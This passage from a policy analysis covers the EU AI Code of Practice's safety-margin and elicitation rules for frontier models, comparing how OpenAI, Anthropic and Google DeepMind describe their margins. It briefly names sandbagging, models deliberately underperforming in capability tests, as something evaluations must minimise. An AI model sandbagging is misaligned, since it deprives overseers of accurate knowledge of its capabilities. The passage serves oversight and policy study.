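The developer must update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one is due within a month. When the developer itself changes the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points that they choose and must justify. METR's template suggests testing at every doubling of effective compute, at the end of each post-training phase, and just before a model gets new tools. The last two triggers are important because tracking effective compute alone would have missed the gains from reasoning training.

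The elicitation standard in Appendix 3.2 is stricter than any in the company policies described so far. Developers must use at least "state-of-the-art" techniques that minimise both under-elicitation and sandbagging. They must match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers, whereas Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind left open how much effort is enough. They must also match the tools and scaffolds that users are likely to have. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

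Because the state of the art advances, a method that met the standard in 2025 may fall short in 2027. The test has to improve with each model generation even if the margin stays the same, so the elicitation gap should grow more slowly than it would under a fixed test. Some gap will remain because nobody can test with techniques that don't exist yet.

### How signatories describe their margins

None of the three largest signatories in this field publishes the size of its safety margin. Anthropic relies on the judgements in its Risk Reports, and Google DeepMind relies on alert thresholds that it can change. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level, but does not say how long before.

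OpenAI relies on the unspecified "appropriate safety margins" in its Frontier Governance Framework, which doubles as its public summary under the Code. Some of the framework's other commitments are looser than the Code's:

| Subject | The Code | OpenAI's public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Six-monthly report | Update it unless capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged | Decide whether to update it, with no update if capabilities have not "materially" changed |
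| Lighter tests | Run them continuously at set trigger points | "May" run them "from time to time" |
| Harmful manipulation | Define measurable tiers | Describes no tiers and calls the approach exploratory |

The first difference matters most for a safety margin. A better scaffold changes a model's affordances, meaning what it can use, and OpenAI's exception doesn't mention affordances. The last difference is also serious, because a margin can't be set without a threshold. The Code lets developers use other criteria for some risks, but not for manipulation. OpenAI's full framework, which only the AI Office receives, may be closer to the Code. The public summary contains no forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers and doesn't mention how accurate earlier assessments were.

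METR's template suggests that the allowance for under-elicitation could draw on "historical precedent". It gives no number for the margin, but it defines one cyberattack tier precisely enough for a margin to be calculated. A model reaches that tier if it succeeds half the time on challenges that would take a median expert eight hours. In AISI's cyber tests, a larger token budget lengthened the time horizon sevenfold. If the same increase applied here, a developer that still tested at the smaller budget would need to set its alert at 8 ÷ 7, or about 1.1 hours, before allowing for any growth.

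Other signatories had published less. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* listed Mistral AI among six developers that had promised a safety framework but not published one. The published frameworks scored low on the review's 65 criteria, which were drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The review describes these criteria as an aspiration, not as current or achievable practice.

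Unlike the EU Code, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not appear to require a safety margin. SB 53 requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks but, as Anthropic notes with approval, leaves them flexibility in how they implement their safety measures. The RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks.

### Flexibility or a fixed number

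Anthropic argued for public visibility into safety practices "while preserving private sector agility" when it announced that it would sign the Code. Its own history supports the argument for agility, because if the Code had copied Anthropic's sixfold buffer from 2023, it would now contain a number that the company has dropped.

Critics mostly object to how much developers decide for themselves. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers have considerable discretion over how they evaluate biological risks, and that differences in methods, baselines and reporting formats make the results hard to compare. Martino Lena adds that developers don't have to disclose choices, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. CSET considers the requirement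 to define tiers in advance a safeguard, because it prevents a developer from relaxing its standards just before a release. But the margin can change from one release to the next, and outsiders may not see the change, because developers have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Code is more precise about security, where it defines a typical outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar definition for elicitation would let the AI Office check whether a developer had tested its model as hard as that attacker could, without setting the size of the margin. The AI Office could also ask each developer for the size of its last few margins and the gains that followed. It already receives details of the margins in the Model Reports, so it could compare them across companies,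 which no single developer can do.
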